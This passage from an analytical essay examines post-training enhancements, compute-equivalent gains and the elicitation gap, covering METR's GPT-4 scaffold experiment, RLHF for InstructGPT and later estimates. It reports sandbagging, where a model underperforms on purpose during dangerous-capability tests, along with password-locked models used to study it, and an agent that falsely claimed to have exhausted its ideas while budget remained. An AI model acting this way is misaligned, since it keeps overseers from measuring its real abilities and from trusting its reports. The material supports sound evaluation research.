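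The opposite error is more common. If extra training barely improves performance on some test, even a modest enhancement equals an enormous amount of compute. The most extreme example is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and his co-authors fitted a simple curve to PaLM's scores on the MATH benchmark and got a CEG of 1.2 million for the fine-tuning combined with majority voting. They called some of these estimates implausibly high, but their main table still gives this combination a CEG above 2,000 on two maths benchmarks. That figure seems to come from the same kind of fit, since the curve for the second benchmark gave 2,400. Their direct comparison of models supports only a CEG above 67, for the fine-tuning alone.

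Selection also raises the estimates. People who invent a technique tend to test it on tasks where it works well, and they are more likely to compare it with a bigger model if the comparison makes the technique look good. Davidson and his co-authors then generally kept the highest value they could find for each benchmark. Their numbers are therefore estimates of what an enhancement can do on a task that suits it. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, while a larger training run tends to help with most tasks.

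Some of the most interesting enhancements have no CEG. For example, researchers had connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware to make an agent that could plan and run chemical experiments. No amount of extra training would let a bare language model operate the hardware, so *C′* doesn't exist. This problem is greatest for scaffolds and tools, which Aschenbrenner expected to turn chatbots into agents. CEG is therefore better suited to measuring improvements on test questions than the "step-changes in usefulness" he had in mind.

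The CEG can change with the size of the model. Davidson and his co-authors measured it by how much more compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. They pointed out that one could instead measure how much compute an enhanced model could save without getting worse, and that the two answers differ if the gain depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the second approach for pre-training algorithms. It replaces the single number with a function *f*(*C*), such that the better algorithm needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match what the older one achieves with *C*. This definition could also apply to post-training enhancements, and it would suit those that only start to work once a model is large enough, as tool use did for Toolformer.

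### From "above 5" to "5 to 30"

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, most of the gains are above 5x and some are above 20x. Aschenbrenner's essay gives a range of 5x to 30x. Epoch AI's summary, published under the paper's title, gives the same range and calls it typical "for relevant benchmarks".

The paper gives no such upper limit, and couldn't easily have given one, since most of its values are lower bounds. Several are far above 30, including one of more than 3,900 for training on human feedback, which the paper treats as too optimistic. It concludes that enhancements can cheaply match a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. But the second set of results for chain of thought is well below 5. The range of 5 to 30 fairly describes the middle of the table, for tasks where each technique works. It is not an estimate of how much a typical enhancement improves a model overall, or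 of the combined effect of several.

### Two lists that only partly match

The paper's definition is closest to the second of Aschenbrenner's three descriptions, improvements beyond a better base model at a fraction of the cost. The definition doesn't require that anything was holding the model back. For example, one of the paper's data enhancements fine-tunes a small model on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This gives the small model new material, which is hard to describe as removing a hobble. The Minerva fine-tuning, which took about 10% as much compute as PaLM's pre-training, also looks more like additional schooling.

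The survey and Aschenbrenner's essay both list tools, scaffolding and chain of thought. Both also include RLHF, though the survey classes it as a data enhancement. The essay's list of past achievements has no separate entry for solution choice, few-shot prompting, cleaned or synthetic data, or retrieval from a database. Aschenbrenner discusses Minerva under algorithmic efficiency instead of unhobbling, as the expensive starting point of his example.

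Conversely, the survey has no entry for the unspecified updates to GPT-4 after its release, or for context length. It mentions lengthening a context window only as a task that researchers gave AI agents, which had to fine-tune a small open model to do it. Longer context is a post-training enhancement when it is added that way, but it falls outside the survey's definition when it is part of a model's original design and training. Aschenbrenner counted it as unhobbling in both cases. Because the survey gives no figure for context length, his "5 to 30 times" doesn't cover one of the six achievements he listed.

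### Adding the gains together

Davidson and his co-authors expected developers to keep finding and combining enhancements, but they didn't know how much the combinations would help and suspected diminishing returns. Enhancements matter for policy as well as forecasting because anyone with access to a model can add cheap ones long after its release. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommended a safety margin.

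In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the combined gain from these enhancements, which the survey had left out, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, to learn how much more capable a model would become in the years after someone published or stole it. They described the result as unfinished and said it involved a lot of guesswork.

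They first scaled each gain down to a hypothetical "average task". For WebGPT's browser they started from a CEG of 20 on question answering, treated it as useful for two out of five kinds of task, and multiplied by two-fifths to get 8. (A geometric average, which suits quantities that multiply, would have given about 3.) They then added the other tools in order of publication, using an exponent between 0 and 1 to express how well each one combines with what came before. Retrieval had a CEG of 2 and an exponent of 0.2 because it resembles web browsing, and Toolformer had 7 and 0.3:

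8 × 2<sup>0.2</sup> × 7<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 16

They did much the same for the other four types. To combine the types, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the last:

total CEG = C<sub>0</sub> × C<sub>1</sub><sup>M</sup> × C<sub>2</sub><sup>M²</sup> × C<sub>3</sub><sup>M³</sup> × C<sub>4</sub><sup>M⁴</sup>, with M = 0.6

The last totals, from late 2023, are 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into a combined gain of about 45,000, or 4.7 OOMs. Multiplying the five totals without a discount would give about 860 million, so the result depends more on the guess about how well enhancements combine than on almost anything the original papers measured.

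Lifland, Becker and Campos fitted a line to their estimates that rises by 1 OOM a year. This would make enhancements as important as Aschenbrenner's other two drivers combined, since he assumed 0.5 OOMs a year for each. The slope ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 OOMs a year under other values of M that they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

Part of the trend is just higher spending, because developers were using increasing amounts of compute to run each enhanced model. Davidson and his co-authors had estimated that LATS multiplies the running cost by 80, but its inventors told Lifland and colleagues that the figure was about 168. The total also fails a check that the three forecasters suggested. They thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming through enhancements alone, which would cap the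 gain on that task at less than 4 OOMs. Their formula already gives a larger gain than this for the average task. Either the total is too high, or an old model can't benefit from most of the enhancements it includes.

The survey found one piece of evidence that enhancements combine well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, it estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 4 for ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, and 400 for LATS. Multiplying these gives 1,600, the expected gain if the two combined perfectly, and the survey's estimate for both together was about 1,850. But all of these estimates are extrapolated from the difference between just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

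By the end, Lifland, Becker and Campos no longer trusted the measure. They recommended running future experiments on a fixed base model and mostly tracking raw performance instead of converting it into compute.

### Newer estimates

Lifland restated the figure as about 10 times a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025), adding that people should take it "very lightly". He gave it little weight himself, since his estimate for all software progress, including enhancements, was only 6.3 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate from Anthropic that enhancements add a factor of 3 a year on top of better training algorithms. This is about 0.5 OOMs, the same as each of Aschenbrenner's other drivers, and would support his judgement that the three are of similar size. But it is one company's informal estimate, and the paper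 notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023, which is too short a period for a reliable trend.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, is the most direct update to the survey. It applies the CEG to models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of ordinary GPT models and used it to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. This is no larger than many gains in the 2023 survey, but it applies much more widely, since only about a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement.

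The earlier problems remain, because these models also spend more compute on each answer and Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model some of them came from. It added that for very large gains, the equivalent training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text in the world for it. Controlled experiments would help. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports some on a small version of GPT-2, but they measure the CEG of pre-training algorithms, which are much easier to switch on and off in a small model than an agent scaffold is.

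Other researchers compare finished models, so they don't need to isolate each technique. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less training compute. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with about 3 for pre-training alone in earlier data. Post-training may not explain the whole difference, because the two figures cover different years and small models can catch up by learning from the outputs of larger ones. Davidson and his co-authors counted such learning as an enhancement, but Lifland excluded it from his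 forecasts because it can't improve the best models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to what Lifland, Becker and Campos had recommended. They use thousands of benchmark results to estimate the score a developer can reach with a given pre-training budget and the post-training methods of the day, and examine how stable that relationship is over time. Better post-training would appear as a higher score for the same budget, so the gain could be measured in percentage points without imagining a larger model. But such a curve can't separate the effect of a new prompt from that of a new tool or better training data.

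## The GPT-4 experiment on the elicitation gap

METR published an experiment on a fixed base model in March 2024, the same month that Lifland, Becker and Campos called for such experiments. METR gave successive versions of GPT-4 the same set of tasks, then improved the program around the model and tested it again. METR ran the experiment to find out how far a safety test can understate what a model can do, but three months later Aschenbrenner cited the result as evidence for unhobbling.

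Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability, through methods such as prompting, fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it would get with further elicitation.

### Why evaluators add a safety margin

A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it a poor prompt or a faulty tool.

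METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024) give three reasons to work on a model before testing it. Someone may modify it later, such as a thief who steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or an employee with access to them. Even if the weights stay safe, users of a popular product may find prompts and tools that the evaluators missed. Finally, active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to cheat by training a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

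The example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines shows where a margin would go. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, so that level *n* holds tasks of 4<sup>n</sup> to 4<sup>n+1</sup> minutes. The evaluator works out the model's average success rate at each level, adds these averages to get a total *L*, and converts the total into a "horizon" in hours:

*H* = 4<sup>L</sup> / 60

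For example, an agent might always succeed on tasks under four minutes, succeed 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time on the next four levels, and never succeed above that. Its *L* would be 3.34 and its horizon 1.7 hours. The evaluator then adjusts the score for improvements that could arrive later and compares the result with a danger threshold.

Poor elicitation can badly distort this score. If an agent gets 30% on one level and would have got 80% with a better prompt, its *L* is half a point too low and its true horizon is twice the measured one. METR thought that a model with a measured horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial (more than 0.1%) risk of catastrophe. But it had not recommended a size for the margin or checked that the horizon rises smoothly with more compute or elicitation. The GPT-4 experiment was a first attempt to estimate how much the margin has to cover.

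### One base model and four scaffolds

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some were its own, such as building a small web server or keeping a process running while another program tries to shut it down. Others came from public benchmarks, including GPQA, the science test that Epoch AI later used for reasoning models. METR called the set a "grab bag". Questions and estimates made up 61% of the final score, which is a lot for a test of agents, and coding and computer administration made up another 36%. METR hadn't used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

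Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Scores had levelled off by that point, so the agents weren't failing for lack of tokens.

METR used four scaffolds, which roughly follow its own progress over the previous year:

- "basic" had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code
- "chat" used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools
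- "all tools" added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images, as well as better prompts
- "all tools + RM" generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest (the reward model was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions)

METR first kept the basic scaffold and changed the model, from the base model to the version OpenAI released in March 2023 and then to the June 2023 update. The only other change in this stage was that METR gave the base model a different prompt, which included a demonstration of how an agent behaves. METR then kept the June version and changed the scaffold. Apart from any effect of the different prompt, gains in the first stage therefore came from OpenAI's post-training, and gains in the second came from METR's own work.

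### What raised the score

With the basic scaffold, the base model had a success rate of 5±2% and the June 2023 version 30±6%. METR's most elaborate scaffold brought the June version to 38±6%. (The margins are 95% confidence intervals.)

Most of the improvement therefore came from OpenAI's post-training. METR found that this gain was comparable, on these tasks, to the gain from switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. It also tentatively concluded that once a developer has done this competently, others can't easily make the model dramatically more capable.

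The second conclusion is much weaker, because METR's own gain of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, the gain has a margin of about 8.5 points. The scaffolds might have done nothing, or they might have added 16 points, raising the score by half. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect of post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and more work would probably have raised its 5%. For some families of tasks, METR also first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent sometimes succeeded. This removed tasks too hard for any GPT-4 agent, so differences between agents at about that level look larger than they would on a more even range of tasks.

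Other limitations of the experiment probably make the remaining gap look too small. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, while a developer or thief with the weights could do more. METR also left out obvious methods, such as training the model on human demonstrations. And the tasks weren't especially dangerous. OpenAI may have put less work into skills that matter for a serious attack, which would leave more easy gains in those skills for someone else to find.

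METR found a small gain from scaffolds, while the 2023 survey reported a compute-equivalent gain above 10 for the scaffold LATS. These results don't necessarily conflict, because METR couldn't test LATS, which assumes an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each. METR's tasks didn't allow that. Scaffolds may help much more when a task offers feedback than when the agent has one attempt. Some scaffolds can also make a model perform worse. When METR ran the same model in versions of AutoGPT and ReAct, both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold.

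### How the essay reports the result

Situational Awareness gives three figures for this experiment: 5% for the base model, 20% for GPT-4 as released, and "nearly 40% today from better posttraining, tools, and agent scaffolding". It attributes the whole increase to unhobbling.

The 5% and the "nearly 40%" match METR's results. The 20% is presumably Aschenbrenner's reading of METR's graph, since METR plots the March 2023 release there but doesn't state its score in the text. The essay omits the June version's 30%, the figure that separates OpenAI's work from METR's.

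Including the 30% figure, the increase has three parts. OpenAI's post-training before release added about 15 points, if the 20% figure is right. Further post-training in its June update added about 10 more, and METR's scaffolds added 8. The June update therefore accounts for more than half of the rise from 20% to nearly 40%. The rest came from the scaffolds, whose true effect might be zero. OpenAI's post-training accounts for about three quarters of the total gain.

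The essay does mention post-training, so its version isn't false, but it lists post-training and scaffolding as separate achievements and then cites a combined number for them. A reader could easily conclude that METR had shown large gains from tools and scaffolds, when the large gain it showed came from training. Training is the least surprising kind of unhobbling and the hardest for outsiders to repeat, because OpenAI controlled the weights.

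Even the 25 points combine the effects of everything OpenAI did between the base model and June 2023. The experiment doesn't show how many of them came from human feedback, training on tool use or anything else.

### Which failures to fix

Evaluators who try to fix every failure will never finish, and they may end up teaching the model the test. METR's guidelines therefore classify failures by how easily further work would remove them.

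"Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on nearly any task. They include cases where the model refuses on ethical grounds, a bug cuts off its instructions, or it submits an answer without checking it while most of its tokens are unused. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on one task but hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step will make fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

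Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of development tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure and either all the other major causes of failure or the five most important ones. They then run a separate set of test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs, they can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They must leave real failures as they are. They can handle tradeoffs either way, but must choose the method beforehand.

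Evaluators could abuse this freedom, so they must not use reruns to lower the score, and a much lower score after reruns counts as evidence of cheating. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, but they don't have to prove that none exists. METR accepted that another team might try 100 strategies and, within a week, find one that works.

Spurious failures are very close to what Aschenbrenner meant by "obvious" handicaps, but the two classifications differ on memory. Aschenbrenner counted the lack of long-term memory as a hobble. METR's examples of real failures include trouble using information from earlier in the context and fitting everything the agent has learned on a long task into the context window. By METR's standard, an evaluator shouldn't assume someone will soon fix these.

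METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Among other weaknesses, METR acknowledged that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly label failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since written its own checklist for elicitation, which includes a pilot study and a proper baseline.

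### When a failed test is reassuring

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines what evaluators can conclude if the model still fails after all this. They have two dangers to rule out. Someone else might get more out of the model than they did, or the model might have done worse in the test than it would in real use, perhaps because it held back on purpose.

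To rule out the first, a developer needs a team of testers more capable than the people it is worried about. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too.

This works only for a limited time, because no team can match the whole machine-learning research community and everything it will publish. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as new techniques appear and respond if the results get worse. It can't withdraw weights that it has published or lost. The margin for a closed model therefore has to cover only the improvements made before the next test, while the margin for an open one has to cover every later improvement in prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

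The second danger, deliberate underperformance, is called "sandbagging". The natural remedy is to fine-tune the model on similar tasks, so that training penalises it for doing badly. Redwood Research gives several reasons why this can fail:

- There may be too few tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model that sandbags on only one of the other five never gets any training against it.
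- Human demonstrations may teach a worse method than the model's own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the humans could make them worse.
- In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, it could avoid trying its best strategies, and training would then never reward them.

The author thought that models at the time could barely reason about sandbagging at all. This judgement needs checking again with every new model.

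Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on a "password-locked" model, which developers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators then try to recover the ability without the password. METR also suggested this check but didn't require it. The check is useful, but a model trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one that learned to do so by itself. The check also works only for abilities that someone already knows how to bring out, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare the recovered performance with.

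### Whether the gap has grown since GPT-4

The later LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one. If so, a model that reaches a danger threshold in tests may already be well past it.

Several commenters disagreed. One thought the gap had probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out abilities on a wide range of tasks. As a rough upper limit, he suggested assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy real-world work as it is at the kinds of tasks it was trained on. Another cited METR's experiment, in which months of scaffolding had achieved less than OpenAI's post-training, but conceded that reasoning models had revealed unused potential in post-training. METR couldn't have found this potential with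 scaffolds and a public fine-tuning service.

Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited* (June 2026) found that much simpler changes could still have a large effect. An agent had to find a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems to a hidden judge's taste, and it could ask the judge to score a limited number of sample poems. When the limit was 10,000, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 stopped after 2,600 on average and reached 0.47 on Fulcrum's scale. With two changes, it used 9,800 and reached 0.85. The agent's score also roughly doubled at lower limits.

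The first change was a prompt containing general advice and a statement that near-perfect results were possible. The second was a "handoff", in which the scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it tried to submit its work. The copy received a summary and all the earlier results. Cruder ways of making the agent continue worked badly. When the scaffold rejected any result until the agent had used 95% of its budget, the agent wasted scores on huge batches of poems. When the scaffold only sent an instruction to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with over half the budget left on average.

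Anthropic has seen some of its models wrap up work too early as they near what they estimate to be the limit of their context window, and it recommends the same kind of handoff. Scaffolds can also improve a fixed model's results on tasks other than poems. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, from 45.3% to 61.6%. That is twice the gain METR got from its scaffolds, but it is the developer's own figure for one benchmark.

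Part of Fulcrum's gain comes from using nearly four times as many scores from the judge. That doesn't explain all of it, because handoffs also helped at a budget of 1,000, where agents were already using almost all the scores available. At that budget, agents with handoffs spent about 2.4 times as many tokens thinking about the same number of scores. The prompt is a bigger problem because it told the agent that a nearly perfect solution existed. This was true, but someone with a real research problem usually doesn't know that. Fulcrum tested only one kind of task and presents its results as proof that such gains are possible.

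METR's guidelines would class most of this gap as spurious, since they list giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. An evaluator who followed them would have to fix the problem before reporting a score. In METR's 2024 experiment, extra tokens had stopped helping by the time the agents reached their limit. Opus 4.6 could make good use of a much larger budget but stopped early by default, so a test that accepted its first submission would have missed almost half of what it could do.

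## Training on human feedback and later post-training

METR traced most of GPT-4's improvement as an agent to OpenAI's post-training, but couldn't tell which part of that training caused it. Aschenbrenner's list names one part, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ends with a vaguer item, "posttraining improvements". OpenAI described its use of RLHF in detail in 2022, when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It said much less about how it later post-trained GPT-4.

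### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of a web page, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced more requests for stories. A page of writing exercises might plausibly continue that way, but the output is useless to someone who wants a story.

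They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.
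3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model gives every answer a score *r*. Its training minimises the following loss, averaged over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

loss = −log σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>)

Here σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. For example, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

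The third step needs no new human ratings because the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors, though it only roughly matches their judgments. When tested on contractors whose ratings it hadn't been trained on, a reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, although the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A model can also drift towards answers that score well but that people wouldn't like, so OpenAI added a penalty for moving too far from the version produced by the first step.

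RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and his co-authors called this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing pre-training text into the third step removed much of it, but not all.

OpenAI reported that training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. That is only 1.6% of the original compute, though about five times the 0.31% that Davidson and colleagues estimated in their survey.

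### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. Situational Awareness treats this result as making the smaller model equivalent to one more than 100 times larger, but only "in terms of human rater preference".

The evidence that people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 is solid. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. That prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers spent an hour each, so more work on prompting might have narrowed the gap further. InstructGPT also did well with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and on prompts that customers had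 written for GPT-3.

The equivalence can disappear on a task with a right answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow feedback telling them to remove offensive words from a sentence. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, and the largest GPT-3 38.5%. Size made a large difference on this task, but training on human feedback brought no improvement.

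The two results are compatible because they measure different things. About 57% of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. When a customer asks for a story, a small model that writes one will usually beat a large model that ignores the request. That win is weak evidence of which model can handle a difficult instruction.

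### Where the figure of 3,900 comes from

The 2023 survey gives InstructGPT a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 3,900 for following instructions, above 130 on three language benchmarks, and little or none on many others. Few techniques in the survey have gains that vary so much from test to test.

The first figure comes from multiplying two comparisons. Davidson and his co-authors looked at how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on a prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. RLHF then improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase did, and 30 × 130 = 3,900. Since OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, the ratio of sizes is also the ratio of training compute. (A footnote in the survey has a different sum, 4 × 130 = 520, which may be left over from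 an earlier draft.)

Taken literally, a ratio of 3,900 means that the smallest InstructGPT was as good as a prompted GPT-3 with 5 trillion parameters. Nobody had trained such a model, and the largest ratio anyone could test with OpenAI's models was 135. The multiplication is valid only if the pattern continues far beyond 135.

By the same measure, prompting alone was worth more than a 130-fold increase in compute. That figure is probably inflated in the same way as Minerva's, because making an untuned GPT-3 larger did little to make people prefer its outputs. It's hard to believe that two people achieved a general gain that large in an hour each. The measure also favours RLHF, which optimises for human preference, so Davidson and his co-authors considered their figure of 3,900 too optimistic.

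One of the three gains above 130 looks wrong for another reason. It comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The survey reports that the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on this test, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the same InstructGPT did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 of its size. If both comparisons use the same score, the small plain model must also have beaten the large one, and human feedback lowered the small model's score, so a CEG of 130 makes no sense. The other two benchmarks, both tests of summarisation, don't obviously have this problem.

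### Ability, or the use of it

Aschenbrenner thought that base models already have the ability before RLHF. He wrote in a footnote that they learn rich internal representations of the world to predict text well, but by default use them "merely to predict the next token in random internet text". On this view, RLHF changes how a model uses its knowledge but adds little to it.

InstructGPT's behaviour in French supports him. More than 96% of OpenAI's fine-tuning data was in English, but the model could also follow instructions in other languages, though it sometimes answered in English. It can hardly have learned French from so little non-English text. It had learned the language in pre-training, and the ability to follow instructions carried over from English. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting.

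OpenAI tested the idea more directly on GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the version trained with RLHF averaged 74.0%. On individual exams, the RLHF model gained 12 points on a chemistry olympiad and 10 on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, but lost 7 on SAT writing and 5 on SAT maths. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a single exam has few questions.

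Multiple choice suits a base model, which only has to pick a letter. OpenAI thought it was difficult to compare the base and post-trained models fairly on free-response questions, because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. On METR's agent tasks, where a model has to choose and carry out actions, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. The strongest argument for calling RLHF unhobbling is that post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam results but greatly increased how much of its ability people could use.

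Some gains are harder to classify as unhobbling. When customers asked for a summary, or for answers based only on a given text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. These percentages don't show whether training brought out an existing ability to stick to the text or improved that ability.

### GPT-4's later gains

The essay's last item has the same problem on a larger scale. Aschenbrenner wrote that since its release, GPT-4 had improved from about 50% to 72% on the MATH benchmark and from about 40% to 50% on the science test GPQA. He added that it had gained nearly 100 points on a leaderboard where users vote between chatbots, similar to the gap between two Claude models whose prices differ by a factor of about 50. He attributed the gains to post-training that "unlocked latent model capability", citing John Schulman, who led that work at OpenAI.

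Even the starting point is uncertain, because a footnote in the essay gives two MATH scores for GPT-4, 42.5% before release and 52.9% in early 2023. The end point matches the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 72.2% on MATH and 49.1% on GPQA, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms of the results from OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public set of test programs.

METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its experiment because it thought the model probably had a different base. If METR was right, some of the improvement may not come from post-training. HotHardware's *OpenAI ChatGPT GPT-4 Turbo Gets A Mid-Life Boost* reports that the April update also brought newer knowledge. (It gives the knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which is doubtful because the model was released on April 9.) A model has to train on newer text to learn about recent events, so better elicitation can't account for the newer knowledge.

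That single update accounts for much of the improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024) lists gains of 8.9% on MATH and 7.9% on GPQA. If these are percentage points, they make up around 40% of the MATH gain reported in the essay and most of the GPQA gain. Epoch AI lists somewhat smaller gains between OpenAI's January and April models, from 40% to 47% on the hardest MATH problems and from 42% to 47% on a selection of GPQA questions.

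Even if the base model had stayed the same, the MATH score could have risen for several reasons. OpenAI might have trained the model to write out its working more carefully, which would bring out methods it already knew. It might also have trained the model on thousands of worked solutions that taught it new methods, or on problems very close to those in the test. To tell these apart, an outsider would need the training data and the base model. They could then test whether the base model already solved the same problems with a good prompt or in one of many attempts. OpenAI released neither. Schulman was in a position to know, but nobody outside the company could check his use of "unlocked".

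### Lambert's case for elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open OLMoE models, expanded this description into a general account of post-training in 2025. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team then spends the season improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more from this work than from a new chassis. He argues that post-training likewise extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 had come from post-training.

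Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct. Between its first and second versions, his team raised its average score on a set of evaluations from 35 to 48 "without touching the majority of pretraining". A developer can therefore gain a lot without starting again, but the gain may not all have been elicitation, because Lambert counts "mid-training" as post-training. Mid-training includes training on high-quality web text near the end of pre-training, which Aschenbrenner would probably have called an improvement to the base model.

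The usual objection is that post-training teaches skills. Lambert gives the example of OpenMathInstruct 2, a maths dataset on which models kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples. A model that only needed a reminder shouldn't need so many. He replies that most of the gain comes early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems gives much better results than imitating millions of examples. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to tell when a skill is really new and often safer to assume that it came from pre-training. That assumption is sensible for an engineer choosing what to try first, but using it as evidence for the theory is circular, because it presumes that skills of unknown origin were already there.

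### What open models show

Lambert accepts elicitation but rejects its best-known formulation, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. The original evidence was that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can turn a base model into a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) summarises later work by Raghavendra and others, who found that format and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples but that reasoning keeps improving with more. Lambert takes this as a sign that post-training does much more than adjust style.

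Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the argument by measuring how much information a model still needs. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ, given a model θ, as

C(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches δ when it can use θ

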